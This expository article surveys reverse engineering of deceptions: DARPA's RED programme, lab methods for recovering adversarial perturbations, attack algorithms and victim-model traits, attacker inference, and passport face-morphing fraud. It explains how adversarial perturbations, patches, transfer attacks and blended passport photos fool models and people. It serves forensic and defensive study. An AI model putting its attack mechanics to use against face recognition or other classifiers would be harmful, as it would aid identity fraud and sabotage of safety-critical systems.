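# Reverse engineering of deceptions in biometrics, autonomous driving and healthcare

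## What reverse engineering of deceptions is and why high-stakes systems might need it

Reverse engineering of deceptions means inferring from a manipulated input how someone manipulated it. The input may be a passport photograph, a voice on the telephone, a medical scan or the readings of a car's sensors. It counts as a deception when it leads a machine-learning model or a person to a wrong conclusion that the attacker wanted. An investigator tries to work out what the attacker changed, which software and settings they used, which model they targeted and, with luck, who they were.

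Reverse engineering of a deception usually starts with a model's wrong answer, such as when a border gate accepts a stranger's face, a car crosses a junction without stopping, or a program that reads scans reports a tumour in a healthy lung. Models also make such mistakes without being attacked, so someone has to find out whether the input was genuine. In a much-cited example from DARPA (2019), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, visual alterations to a stop sign led a self-driving car's model to read it as a 45 mph speed limit, though a person would have read the sign easily. After a crash at that junction, an engineer would have to work back from the speed-limit reading to the altered sign.

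### The DARPA programme of 2020

The field takes its name from Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED), a programme for which DARPA invited proposals in July 2020. According to the official notice, reproduced in SAM Daily's *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED)* (2020), the programme aimed to develop techniques that automatically identify the toolchain behind an attack, meaning the software, models and settings that produced it. It also aimed to build databases of toolchains and maintain them as they grow. DARPA reasoned that the tools and the people behind an attack are often unclear, and that knowing the tools "may aid in identifying an adversary".

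Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks*, a news report on the call, describes DARPA's example of the idea. An intelligence analyst reviews a video in which an attacker has changed a person's identity so that suspicion falls on the wrong party. A RED system would isolate the altered data and compare its characteristics with those of known deepfake algorithms. DARPA also hoped to learn about the attacker. A slightly modified public tool would suggest someone able to adapt existing software, while an input unlike anything seen before might suggest high skill and large resources.

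Inferring an attacker's character from a tool is much less reliable than matching an input to that tool. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (Dotter, Xie and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, cites Guitton and Korzak's earlier argument that the sophistication of a cyberattack does not necessarily indicate who carried it out. DARPA conceded that real toolchains may combine several tools, including some meant to obscure the deception.

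The agency's ambitious long-term goal was to develop techniques that need almost no prior knowledge of a toolchain, learn its signature from very few attacks, group related attacks automatically and work at the scale of the internet. RED belonged to a DARPA scheme that funded short projects to find out whether a very risky idea deserved more investment. Under the scheme's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2019), a team could expect three to nine months for a feasibility study and, if DARPA took up the option, nine to fifteen more for a proof of concept. The two together were not to run much beyond 18 months, and each award was capped at a modest $1 million.

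It is hard to tell from the public record whether RED passed that test. DOT&E's *RED* (2022), an entry from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, names Bruce Draper as project lead and restates the aims. DARPA's *RED*, the agency's page on the programme, also gives aims and no results, and DARPA seems never to have published a final report or opened a database of toolchains to the public. The programme did produce some research papers, including *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022), which is about recovering tiny changes to images and acknowledges RED funding.

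Two related DARPA programmes left more behind than Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED), which left a small academic literature. DARPA's *GARD* describes an effort to make models withstand attacks, and lists a public testbed, a software toolbox and a dataset for studying physical attacks on object detectors. Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), which dealt with falsified media, ended in September 2024. Many of its tools are in an open-source repository, according to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025).

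### The argument for biometrics, driving and healthcare

Yao, Guo and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of that literature's purpose in their monograph *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions on Machine- and Human-Centric Attacks*. Their core question is whether an investigator who has only the attack can recover what the adversary knew and which toolchain they used. They argue that the answer matters most in biometrics, autonomous driving and healthcare, where "defense against and diagnosis of attacks are paramount".

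Here, "diagnosis" means a finding about the attack, such as whether someone tampered with a medical scan and how. The term can be confusing in a hospital, where a radiologist's diagnosis concerns the patient.

Yao and colleagues say the three fields are important but give little argument for it. Their four technical chapters cover attacked and generated images in general, and none is about border gates, cars or hospitals. They could have argued that in all three fields a model's output can lead directly to an act that is difficult to undo, such as letting a traveller through or operating on a patient. Someone will later have to explain that act, and whether the remedy is to repair the model or to look for a culprit depends on the explanation.

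It is less clear how often real adversaries carry out such attacks. Dotter and colleagues thought in 2021 that it was "only a matter of time" before adversaries caused real harm with these techniques, but the cases they listed, against Tesla's Autopilot, Amazon's Alexa and Microsoft's Azure, were demonstrations by researchers. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined attacks that hide objects from military AI and found many infeasible in practice because they require too much knowledge of the target and impractical means of delivery. As late as March 2025, in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the DARPA programme manager Bastian told prospective contractors that nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial AI attacks in operational settings.

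Those doubts concern military systems and attacks on models, and they apply poorly to forged faces and voices, which a forger may be able to make without knowledge of any model. In the same month as Bastian's talk, DARPA said in its announcement on deepfakes that the threat from manipulated media was growing because automated tools had become easier to obtain. The need for diagnosis therefore depends heavily on the kind of manipulation.

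### Targets and kinds of manipulation

Yao and colleagues divide attacks by their target. A machine-centric attack misleads a model, often with a change that no person would notice. A human-centric attack misleads a viewer or listener, typically with media from a generative model, a program that produces new images, speech or video. The two categories can overlap in practice, since a forged scan may have to fool both a radiologist and the software that reads scans alongside them.

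Four kinds of manipulation matter for the three fields, and they leave different things to find.

A perturbation is a change to the input's values, often too small to see and spread over the whole image. If *x* is the original image and *δ* the perturbation, the model receives

*x′* = *x* + *δ*, with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel value *i*.

The attacker looks for a perturbation *δ* within the limit *ε* that makes the model give a wrong output. The resulting image *x′* is an adversarial example. The model the attacker used to compute it is the victim model, which may differ from the model that later receives the image. *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (Goebel, Bunk and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the scale with a photograph of a panda, whose perturbation had to be amplified 127 times to be visible on the page.

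An adversarial patch is a visible pattern confined to one region of the image. The attacker can print it or show it on a screen, without access to the image file. The altered stop sign is a similar attack. In the same notation, the patched image is *x′* = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*p*, where *p* is the pattern and the mask *m* equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, so the pattern completely replaces the part of the image it covers.

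Sensor spoofing feeds a sensor false physical signals, such as laser pulses that imitate an obstacle in front of a car. The recording may accurately show what the sensor received, so an investigator who looks only for edits to the file may find no sign of the attack.

Generated or edited media are images, recordings or videos made wholly or partly with a generative model or editing software. Unlike a wholly synthetic face, an edited scan has an original, and an archive may still hold a copy of it.

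### Five questions about a suspect input

An investigator can ask questions ranging from what an operator must know within seconds to what a court may want to know a year later.

An operator who knows that someone altered an input can reject it. For example, the gate can send the traveller to an officer, and the clinic can repeat the scan. If a reliable test finds no manipulation, engineers can look for the cause of an error in the model and its training data. A test's false alarm rate is the share of genuine inputs that it flags as manipulated, and its miss rate is the share of manipulated inputs that it passes as genuine. Making the test stricter normally lowers the miss rate and raises the false alarm rate.

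Even a test with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a gate processes 100,000 genuine photographs and 10 manipulated ones, using a test with a false alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%. The test flags 1,000 honest travellers and 9 attackers, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. The operator therefore needs further evidence before accusing anyone.

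Yao and colleagues describe methods that take an image and output a mask of the manipulated region. A reviewer can use the mask to go straight to the suspect part of a scan, and a system can ignore that region and base its decision on the rest. A perturbation often covers the whole image, in which case a mask does not help. The monograph therefore also covers adversarial saliency, meaning which areas of the image contributed most to the wrong output.

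Recovering the original input lets an operator run the decision again and correct it. If the attacker added a perturbation *δ*, this amounts to estimating *δ* and subtracting it. Yao and colleagues note that this is related to adversarial purification, which cleans an image to reduce the attack's effect on the model's prediction. However, a cleaned image may yield the right label and still be a poor copy of the original, and a doctor who has to judge a patient's tissue needs an accurate copy. If the attacker has replaced part of the image outright, any reconstruction from the image alone is an educated guess, so an archived copy of the original is more useful than an algorithm.

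Reverse engineering of deceptions aims to identify the method an attacker used. For an adversarial example, this includes the attack algorithm, its settings and the victim model. For a generated image, it includes the generator, and one method in the monograph estimates 37 of the generator's design and training settings from its images. The investigator has only the attacked inputs, whereas researchers in older work on reverse-engineering models could usually query the model and study its outputs.

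Knowing the attack method allows an operator to link incidents. For example, two clinics that find traces of the same unusual toolchain have reason to share their findings. It also helps to strengthen the system. Goebel and colleagues point out that engineers who know an attack's settings can retrain a model against it more accurately. If the victim model, which the attacker used to compute the perturbation, is one of the operator's private models, it may have leaked. All this assumes that the investigator's software can recognise the method. Dotter and colleagues gave their classifier no category for unknown attacks and recommended adding one in future work.

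Identifying the attacker would let someone hold them to account, but the input alone rarely reveals who they are. Dotter and colleagues treat the attack method as one of several indicators, along with intent and infrastructure, that analysts would combine before naming a threat group. They mention political sanctions and legal proceedings as possible consequences. Many attack tools are free to download, and two strangers who use the same tool with the same settings may leave the same traces. Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) prove in *SHERLOC* that, for simple models, different attackers can produce an identical attack. Naming a person will normally take evidence from outside the input, such as access logs or payment records.

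The literature confusingly uses "attribution" for both of the last two questions. Goebel and colleagues attribute an image to an attack algorithm. In DARPA's *Semantic Forensics*, attribution means inferring whether media come from a particular organisation or individual. A system that identifies algorithms well may not help a prosecutor who needs to know who was responsible.

### Detection, defence and diagnosis

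Detection addresses only the first of the five questions. It filters inputs before they reach the model, so the model itself doesn't have to change. Making a model robust, which is what defence usually means, addresses none of them. A robust model should give the right output whether or not someone has tampered with the input, so its operator may never learn that there was an attack. Goebel and colleagues add that robustness generally reduces accuracy significantly, on clean inputs as well as attacked ones.

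Diagnosis follows detection and depends on it. Dotter and colleagues assume that something has already identified the input as adversarial, so an attack that the detector misses will go undiagnosed unless its consequences draw attention. A crash draws attention at once, but a misread scan may take months to surface, and a false passport may never be noticed. The three fields therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to start an investigation.

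The findings can also improve defences, even when they are partly wrong. Choi and colleagues had their software infer a hypothetical attacker from observed attacks, then trained simple models to resist it. The inferred attacker did not have to match the real one for the models to gain nearly all the robustness that knowing the real attacker would have given them.

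## Laboratory tests of recovering an attack from an attacked image

Much of the experimental work on reverse engineering of deceptions concerns perturbations. The investigator has only the attacked image, *x′* = *x* + *δ*, in which *x* is the original and *δ* the perturbation. The attacker computed *δ* by running an attack algorithm *A* on the image against a victim model *θ*, within a strength limit *ε*:

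*δ* = *A*(*x*, *θ*, *ε*).

An investigator can try to recover the attack by estimating the perturbation *δ*, using the estimate to identify the algorithm and its strength, and then inferring what kind of model the attacker used. Estimating *δ* comes first because it contains the evidence about the algorithm and the model, and the much stronger signal of the picture tends to mask that evidence.

Three studies from 2022 and 2023, one for each step, laid the foundations, and DARPA funded all of them. Later work extended the tests to more attacks and, in 2026, to the attacker's beliefs and aims.

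Attack algorithms differ in how they use the victim model, which affects how much they reveal. Some need full access to the model because they calculate its gradient, which shows how a change to each pixel would affect the model's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step along the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) looks for a perturbation that is as small as possible. The Square attack tries random changes instead of using the gradient, and keeps those that bring the model's answers closer to a mistake.

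### Estimating the perturbation

Gong and colleagues, in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, tried to estimate perturbations by denoising. They used FGSM, PGD and CW to perturb photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, in attacks on five image classifiers. They then trained a denoiser, a network that turns an attacked image into a cleaned one, on pairs of attacked and original images. They estimated the perturbation by subtracting the cleaned image from the attacked one.

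The denoiser was initially trained only to match the original image pixel by pixel. The victim model then gave the cleaned image its original label in just 42.8% of cases. Pixel differences are a poor measure of success because the perturbation is already tiny. A denoiser can produce an image very close to the original and still leave the part of the perturbation that misleads the model. If it removes too much, it may erase detail that the model needs to recognise the object.

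Gong and colleagues therefore added a penalty for mismatched predictions. Write *x̂* for the cleaned image, *δ̂* = *x′* − *x̂* for the estimated perturbation and *f* for a known classifier. The denoiser learns to minimise

|*x̂* − *x*| + *λ*·[CE(*f*(*x̂*), *f*(*x*)) + CE(*f*(*x* + *δ̂*), *f*(*x′*))].

CE stands for cross-entropy, which grows as two predictions move apart, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. The term with *x̂* pushes the cleaned image towards the original's label. The term with *x* + *δ̂* checks whether adding the estimated perturbation to the true original causes the same mistake as the real attack.

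With this penalty and extra training images made by cropping and splicing, 85.7% of cleaned images got their original label back. The estimated perturbation reproduced the attack's wrong label in 80.4% of cases, compared with 72.0% for plain denoising. The same training without the penalty restored only 47.6% of the original labels, so almost all the gain in restored labels came from the penalty.

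The penalty raised the average distance between the cleaned image and the original from 9.3 to 13.0, so the cleaned image was a less exact copy even though the model classified it better. An existing defence, Denoised Smoothing, restored slightly more labels (86.6%), but its estimates reproduced the attack in only 72.5% of cases. The new method's advantage was therefore in describing the attack, and an operator who only wants the right label would gain little from it.

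Results on attacks absent from the training data were uneven. For AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, the denoiser restored the correct label in 94.6% of cases, and even plain denoising did so in 84.7%. Against a Wasserstein attack, which shifts brightness between nearby pixels, the denoiser restored 97.5% of labels, but the estimated perturbation reproduced the attack in only 37.5% of cases. An investigator can therefore clean an image successfully and still have a poor estimate of how the attacker changed it. The method restored the smallest share of labels, 36.3%, when the attacker knew the denoiser and designed the perturbation to survive it.

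An investigator can also restore a label without estimating the perturbation, by attacking the image a second time. Gong and colleagues tested this under the favourable assumption that the investigator knew the true label, the victim model and the limit on the attack's strength. The second attack restored up to 99.8% of labels. However, the perturbation inferred this way reproduced the original attack in at most 7.2% of cases, and the resulting image was further from the original image than the attacked image had been.

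Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, have since developed the idea into a method that does not need the true label. Their software lowers the model's confidence in its current label until the label changes. This often works because many attacks push an image only just across the boundary between two classes, so a small push can send it back. The method needs no training and also works on speech. It works less well on attacks that leave the image far from the boundary, as some attacks without access to the gradient do, and on attacks that force a label to which the model had given a very low probability. It could help a machine that must act on the right label at once, but it does not answer the investigator's question about *δ*.

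### Identifying the attack method

Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, treated identifying an attack as a classification task. They used FGSM, two versions of PGD that measure the size of the perturbation differently, the Square attack and a universal patch, which works on many images. They ran every attack except the patch at four strengths, which gave 17 classes. They trained a standard image network on about 124,000 examples to predict the class, and tested it on 52,000 others. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

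The network identified the class correctly in 99.4% of cases when given the true perturbation. Different algorithms therefore leave distinctive traces even when they attack the same model at the same strength. With only the attacked image, the network's accuracy averaged 54.8% and varied widely between training runs.

An investigator can calculate the true perturbation only if an archive still holds the original image. For other cases, Nicholson and Emanuele estimated the perturbation by compressing each attacked image with JPEG and subtracting the compressed version from the attacked one. JPEG discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and much of a perturbation is such detail. The network identified the class from the difference in 85% of cases. Compressed sensing, a more elaborate way of reconstructing the image, gave only 55%, hardly better than using the attacked image directly.

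The 85% accuracy depends on how finely the list divides the strengths. When Nicholson and Emanuele added four weaker settings of one version of PGD, accuracy with the JPEG estimate fell to 72%, while accuracy with the true perturbation stayed at 97%. Weak perturbations were the hardest to classify. Nicholson and Emanuele suggested that future systems should identify the algorithm but estimate its strength as a number, which seems sensible because strengths of 0.3 and 0.4 differ only in degree.

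The researchers also checked whether shortcuts could explain the results. The network might have learned only how badly each attack damages image quality, or which wrong labels it tends to produce, and nothing about the form of the perturbation. The attacks showed no obvious grouping by image quality, and the two attacks they compared produced similar wrong labels. This makes the shortcuts less likely but doesn't rule them out.

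Dotter and colleagues reported in 2021 that a network could tell FGSM, CW and a third algorithm, DeepFool, apart, although Nicholson and Emanuele later believed that nobody had yet shown such sorting to be possible. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of colour photographs 32 pixels across, was between 50% and 78%, compared with 33% for guessing. It could not tell different settings of DeepFool apart better than chance.

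Later in 2023, *PRAT* (Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) reported a larger test, using a new dataset of more than 180,000 attacked ImageNet photographs made with 13 attacks against three victim models. In its system, a trained network estimates the perturbation, and a classifier then uses the estimate and the attacked image to identify the attack. The system identified the right attack in 80.1% of cases, compared with 73.2% for the same classifier without the estimate. The two studies used different lists of attacks, so their percentages do not show whether a trained network or JPEG extracts perturbations better.

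Recognition rates also varied widely around the 80.1% average. Of the 13 attacks, the system almost always recognised blurring, reduced contrast and salt-and-pepper noise, which are ordinary distortions that leave obvious patterns. It often confused CW, DeepFool and a similar algorithm, NewtonFool, which all produce very faint perturbations fitted to the individual image. A careful attacker would probably prefer attacks of this kind, so the average may overstate how well the method would work in practice. The system recognised FGSM more often when the attack was stronger, in 74.9% of cases at a low strength and 94.5% at a high one.

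The system built by Ambati and colleagues could still partly recognize an attack's traces when the victim model changed. After training only on attacks computed against one model, ResNet50, it scored 75.4% on further attacks against ResNet50 and 69.8% on attacks against a quite different model, InceptionV3. Recognizing new kinds of attack was harder. When some attacks were withheld from training and the system only had to place each of them in one of three broad families, it chose the right family in 57.2% of cases.

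### Inferring the victim model

The perturbation also depends on the victim model, so it may reveal something about that model's design. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this inference "model parsing", a term they took from research on identifying the generators of synthetic images.

The team trained 135 victim models, one for every combination of four attributes:

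- architecture, with five options;
- kernel size, meaning the width of the small window through which the model scans an image, with three options;
- activation function, the rule that turns the input of each unit in the network into its output, with three options;
- sparsity, the share of the model's connections that the designer has removed, with three options.

They used seven types of attack on these models, some in two versions, and trained a small network to predict the attributes from the results. Another network could first estimate the perturbation, as in the work on denoising.

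The clearest comparison keeps the architecture fixed, using the 27 ResNet9 models and photographs from CIFAR-10. The network had to identify three attributes with three options each, so guessing would get each attribute right one third of the time. The table gives the network's accuracy for five of the attacks, including NES, which estimates the gradient by querying the model.

| Attack | From the attacked image | From the estimated perturbation | From the true perturbation |
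|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| PGD | 67% | 83% | 95% |
| NES | 41% | 59% | 83% |
| CW | 35% | 64% | 97% |
| Square | 39% | 44% | 44% |

CW and Square seem to give equally poor results from the attacked image, but for different reasons. The true CW perturbation gives 97%, so it contains ample information about the victim model, but it is so faint that it is hard to separate from the picture. A better estimator could help a great deal. With Square, even the true perturbation gives only 44%, because the attack's random search depends little on the model's internal workings, so a better estimator would hardly help.

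These percentages overstate how often an investigator would get the whole description right, because Yao and colleagues averaged the accuracy over the attributes. If errors on the three attributes were independent, 83% accuracy on each would make all three right less than 60% of the time. The test attacks also came from the same 27 trained models as the training attacks, and only the photographs were new. The comparison therefore does not show how well the network would describe a model that someone else had trained to the same design.

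Accuracy was again lower for weaker perturbations. With the estimated perturbation, halving the attack strength reduced accuracy on PGD from 83% to 76%. Yao and colleagues also found that attacks revealed less about the victim model when it had been trained to resist perturbations, probably because such models have weaker gradients. Making a model more robust may thus also make it harder to trace the attacks that still succeed.

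Accuracy also fell on types of attack that were not in the network's training data, but it fell less when they were similar to the attacks used in training. A network trained on PGD did better on FGSM when both limited the largest change to any pixel. Attacks that limit the overall size of the perturbation formed a second group of similar attacks, and NES and a related attack that also estimates the gradient from queries formed a third. Training on four attacks together improved the results on every attack except Square. An investigator therefore needs training examples close to each attack, but not necessarily examples of the attack itself.

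Detection seems to carry over to new attacks much more easily. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a detector trained only on FGSM reached an average accuracy of 99.8% on other gradient-based attacks. A detector needs only the features that attacks share, not the ones an investigator needs to tell them apart, so it may reliably flag a new attack but give little information about its origin.

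### Tracing transferred attacks

Attackers often have no access to the model they want to fool. They can instead compute a perturbation on a model they control and use it against the target, hoping that it will transfer. Model parsing should then describe the model that the attacker used, which may be quite unlike the target.

Yao and colleagues tested this with PGD and the 27 ResNet9 models. They measured how well attacks computed on each model worked against the others, and how often the parsing network mistook one source model for another. The two results were closely related. Attacks computed on models with ReLU, a common activation function, transferred relatively poorly to models with the smoother functions ELU and tanh, and the network seldom confused those models. Attacks transferred easily between models that differed only in sparsity, and the network often confused them.

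An attack transfers well between two models when their gradients are similar, and similar gradients produce similar perturbations. The attacks that work best on other people's models are therefore the hardest to trace. This limits how much parsing can help investigate a leak. Suppose an operator suspects that an attacker has a stolen copy of its private model. If a public model has nearly the same gradients, a perturbation computed on the public model may look much the same, so a match would not prove theft.

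Dotter and colleagues also expected their method to fail if an attacker computed one perturbation against several models at once, because that would mix the models' traces.

Even a rough description of the source model may help to defend the target. Yao and colleagues changed up to three attributes of the target model to differ from the source's. The unchanged target classified none of the transferred attacks correctly. Changing only the activation function raised its accuracy on them to 50.1%, changing only the sparsity raised it to 10.9%, and changing all three attributes raised it to 66.3% with no loss of accuracy on clean images. The activation function, which parsing identifies well, is thus also a useful attribute to change. However, this defense works only until the attacker switches to another source model, and the operator has to train a new model each time.

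### Inferring the attacker's knowledge, capability and objective

Two attackers can use the same algorithm for different purposes, so the SHERLOC software by Choi and colleagues describes an attacker by three components. These are what the attacker believes the target model to be (knowledge), the changes the attacker can make to an input (capability), and the effect on the model's output that the attacker wants to maximise (objective). Given a set of attacks and the original inputs, SHERLOC searches for an attacker whose best attacks would match those observed.

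The difficulty is that several attackers may fit equally well. A toy case, which is much simpler than the models in the paper, shows why. Suppose an attacker can change a single number by an amount *α*. Let *k* be how strongly the attacker believes the model will react to the change, *o* how much the attacker values that reaction, and *c* how costly it is to make changes. The attacker chooses *α* to maximise

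*o*·*k*·*α* − *c*·*α*².

The best choice of *α* is where the derivative, *o*·*k* − 2*c*·*α*, equals zero, so *α* = *o*·*k*/(2*c*). An attacker with (*k*, *o*, *c*) = (1, 2, 1) chooses *α* = 1. Compared with this attacker, one with (1, 4, 2) wants the result twice as much and penalizes changes twice as heavily, while one with (2, 2, 2) thinks the model is twice as sensitive and penalizes changes twice as heavily. Both also choose *α* = 1, so an investigator who sees only *α* can't tell which of the three was responsible.

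Choi and colleagues prove a more general result for linear models, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. In their version, the attacker faces a hard limit on the size of the change instead of a cost. For any attack and any choice of two of the three components, some version of the third makes that attack the best available choice. For example, whatever the attacker believes and wants, the limit could apply to the very quantity the attacker is trying to maximise and be set at the level the observed attack reached, so that no permitted change could do better. In the toy case, an investigator who knew two of the numbers could work out the third. In the linear models, where matrices replace single numbers, knowing two components and seeing a single attack generally isn't enough to determine the third.

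In experiments on linear models, SHERLOC reproduced the observed attacks almost perfectly but often described the attacker badly. Its estimates of the attacker's capability were scored on a scale where 0 means no better than the starting guess and 1 means as good as knowing the truth. They scored 1.00 on problems with two input variables but only 0.07 with 16, even though SHERLOC had extra information about that capability that a real investigator might lack. On some real datasets the estimates were much worse than the starting guess.

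Observing more attacks helps only if the attack varies with the input. With a linear model, the best direction of attack is often the same for every input, so repeated attacks add little. Choi and colleagues therefore also tested polynomial models, where the best attack does vary. On synthetic data with these models, SHERLOC recovered the attacker's objective and capability almost exactly. It was less accurate on the attacker's knowledge, scoring around 0.5 on problems with 12 variables, and raising the number of observed attacks from 100 to 5,000 barely improved the score. Results on real data were more mixed, although estimates of the objective remained good on a dataset of handwritten digits.

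To measure how much even a wrong description of the attacker helps the defence, Choi and colleagues compared models trained against the inferred attacker with models trained against the real one. They defined the gain as

(inferred − baseline) / (true − baseline),

where each term is the effectiveness of the defence built on that description of the attacker. When SHERLOC inferred the attacker's knowledge, the gain ranged from 0.89 to 1.00, which is the basis for their claim of about 90 to 100%. On the handwritten digits with a linear model, its estimate of the attacker's knowledge was scarcely better than the starting guess, yet the defence achieved 95 to 97% of the possible benefit. The defence needs to anticipate the attacks, and an attacker who exists only in the software will do for that if it attacks in the same way.

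The gain varied more when SHERLOC inferred the objective, from 0.72 to 1.05. A control that received the same background information but no attacks achieved only 0.15 to 0.20, so the observed attacks contributed to the gain. But the possible benefit was often small. On the handwritten digits, even perfect knowledge of the attacker raised the model's probability for the right answer by less than 0.07. Choi and colleagues could not judge defences based on capability because there was too little room for improvement.

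In court, the proof would matter more than the improvement in defense. A prosecutor could not use a reconstructed attacker as evidence of what a suspect knew or intended, because the same inputs would also be consistent with other attackers.

### Small images, known attacks and undefended models

The evidence on victim models comes mainly from very small photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, while a passport photograph or medical scan may have hundreds of times as many. Image size matters less for estimating perturbations and identifying algorithms, because those studies used ImageNet photographs. But CIFAR-10 and ImageNet mostly show everyday objects and animals. Perturbations may be easier or harder to find in faces, road scenes and scans, so the accuracy figures need to be tested separately on those images.

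How the file is handled could matter even more. In the main experiments, the investigator's software received the attacked image directly from the attack software. Outside the laboratory, a phone, a website or an archive may resize and compress an image before anyone suspects it. JPEG compression worked as a tool for extracting perturbations because it removes much of the fine detail that identifies the attack, so a system that stores only a compressed copy may have discarded the evidence. Printing a perturbed image and photographing the print would probably damage the traces further.

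Another weakness is that some of these methods can only choose from a fixed list of answers. The classifier that Nicholson and Emanuele trained must assign every image to one of its 17 classes, even if the image was altered by a new attack or is an untouched photograph. They left unknown attacks to future work. The parsing network likewise can only describe a victim model using the options it has learned. SHERLOC does not need a list of attack algorithms, but the investigator must know the general form of the attacker's problem and have the original inputs. So far Choi and colleagues have tested it only on linear and polynomial models, which are far simpler than the networks that recognise faces or analyse scans.

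Most of the victim models had no defences, and most of the simulated attackers made no effort to avoid identification. The drop to 36.3% against an attacker who knew the denoiser suggests how much this could matter. Nicholson and Emanuele did not test whether attackers could alter their perturbations to make them hard to classify, and Dotter and colleagues warned that an attacker with access to the attribution model might be able to defeat it. Such an attacker might also imitate the traces of another tool. If this worked, an investigator would get a confident but wrong answer about the toolchain, which could do more harm than no answer.

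## Passport photographs blended from two faces

A face morph is an image blended from photographs of two or more people. If a state puts one in a passport, each of those people may be able to travel on it. The attack usually involves an accomplice, who is entitled to a passport and has no criminal record, and a person researchers call the criminal, who wants to travel under the accomplice's name. The accomplice applies for the passport and submits the morph as an ordinary photograph. The clerk accepts it because it looks enough like the accomplice, and the criminal later presents the passport at the border.

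The passport is genuine, so an officer who examines its paper, printing and chip will find nothing wrong. Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls it a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document (Ngan and Grother, 2025, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*). The evidence of manipulation is in the photograph itself, or in how it compares with the people who use the passport.

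The simplest morphing software marks matching points on both faces, such as the corners of the eyes, moves each pair of points to a position in between and mixes the colours. If *A* and *C* are the aligned photographs of the accomplice and the criminal, the morph is

*M* = (1 − *α*)·*A* + *α*·*C*,

where *α* is the criminal's share. Other tools use generative models, which blend compressed descriptions of the two faces and produce a new photograph from the result. The shares need not be equal. Uwe Seidel of Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office told a workshop in October 2025 that 30% of another person's facial features can be enough for a match, according to Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing*.

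Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and accepts two photographs as the same person if their embeddings are similar enough. The threshold has to allow for differences in age, lighting and expression, so a morph, which blends two people's faces, can match both of them. Shukla and Ross (2026) measured these similarities on several standard sets of morphs in *Enhancing Single-Image Facial Demorphing using Multimodal Large Language Models*. In most sets, the morph's average similarity to each contributor was around 0.5, while the two contributors' similarity to each other was less than 0.1 with the same software.

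Face recognition software that recognises people more reliably also tolerates more variation, and so accepts more morphs, according to Busch (2023) in *Morphing Attack Detection*. In May 2026, Mei Ngan of NIST presented figures in which leading developers had greatly reduced their software's ordinary errors over seven years but had hardly reduced its vulnerability to morphs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*.

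Morphs often fool people too. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* describes a study in which untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of evenly blended morphs as photographs of the fraudster. Teaching them about morphs improved the result by only 10%, and other studies found that professionals did no better than the public.

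### Known cases and unknown numbers

In September 2018, German activists obtained a genuine German passport with a photograph that blended the faces of a member of their group and Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. A report in the magazine *Der Spiegel* made the case widely known. The case showed that a passport office would accept a blended photograph, but not how often criminals submit one.

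The Slovenian cases are more worrying because the passports were sold as a business. Busch cites a September 2021 report by Slovenian police, who had detected more than 40 morphing cases at Ljubljana airport in twelve months. Albanian customers could buy a package with a Slovenian passport and a route to Canada through Vienna and Warsaw. Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport* explains that the photograph blended the customer's face with that of the passport's Slovenian owner.

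According to the same article, border inspectors had found over 1,000 morphed passports around Europe, and no one knows how many they missed. Busch's lecture also cites more than 1,000 reported cases, but Busch is the article's main expert, so the two figures are probably the same estimate. Ngan and Grother attribute the detected cases they cite to traditional border security and immigration work, which suggests that detection software played little part in finding them.

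Surveys give very different counts of morphing incidents. iMARS, an EU research project on manipulated identity photographs, asked 20 agencies about their experience. Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* reports that about half had never found a morph and the rest had found between one and five, mostly by eye. That makes roughly 50 cases at most. But when NIST surveyed 112 people at a conference, ten reported more than 200 incidents each in 2024 and another six reported at least 50 each. Those 16 people reported over 2,300 incidents in total, unless several of them counted the same ones.

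The true prevalence of morphs is unknown, because an agency that cannot recognise convincing morphs will report few of them, and people who attend a conference on face recognition may come from agencies with unusually many cases. Busch told the October 2025 workshop that the question of prevalence was "impossible to answer".

A suspicious photograph may not be enough to determine whether there was an attack. Prince's *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection* describes applications that Australia's Department of Home Affairs received through a phone app for travel permits. In several, the inner part of the traveller's face appeared in the head of what seemed to be the same man in a yellow shirt. Whenever either source photograph included glasses, the blended photograph had thin metallic frames with the lower part missing.

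An investigator reverse engineering a deception hopes to find repeated flaws like these, because they connect separate applications to one tool. But the department could not be certain that the photographs were morphs, since it did not have the originals.

### Detection with one photograph or two

A passport office that receives a photograph by post or upload may have nothing to compare it with. Detection software then has to look for traces of blending in that single image, such as ghostly edges around the iris and nostrils or inconsistent skin texture. It can also examine the faint noise that each camera leaves in its pictures, because a morph made from photographs taken with two cameras contains a mixture of their noise patterns.

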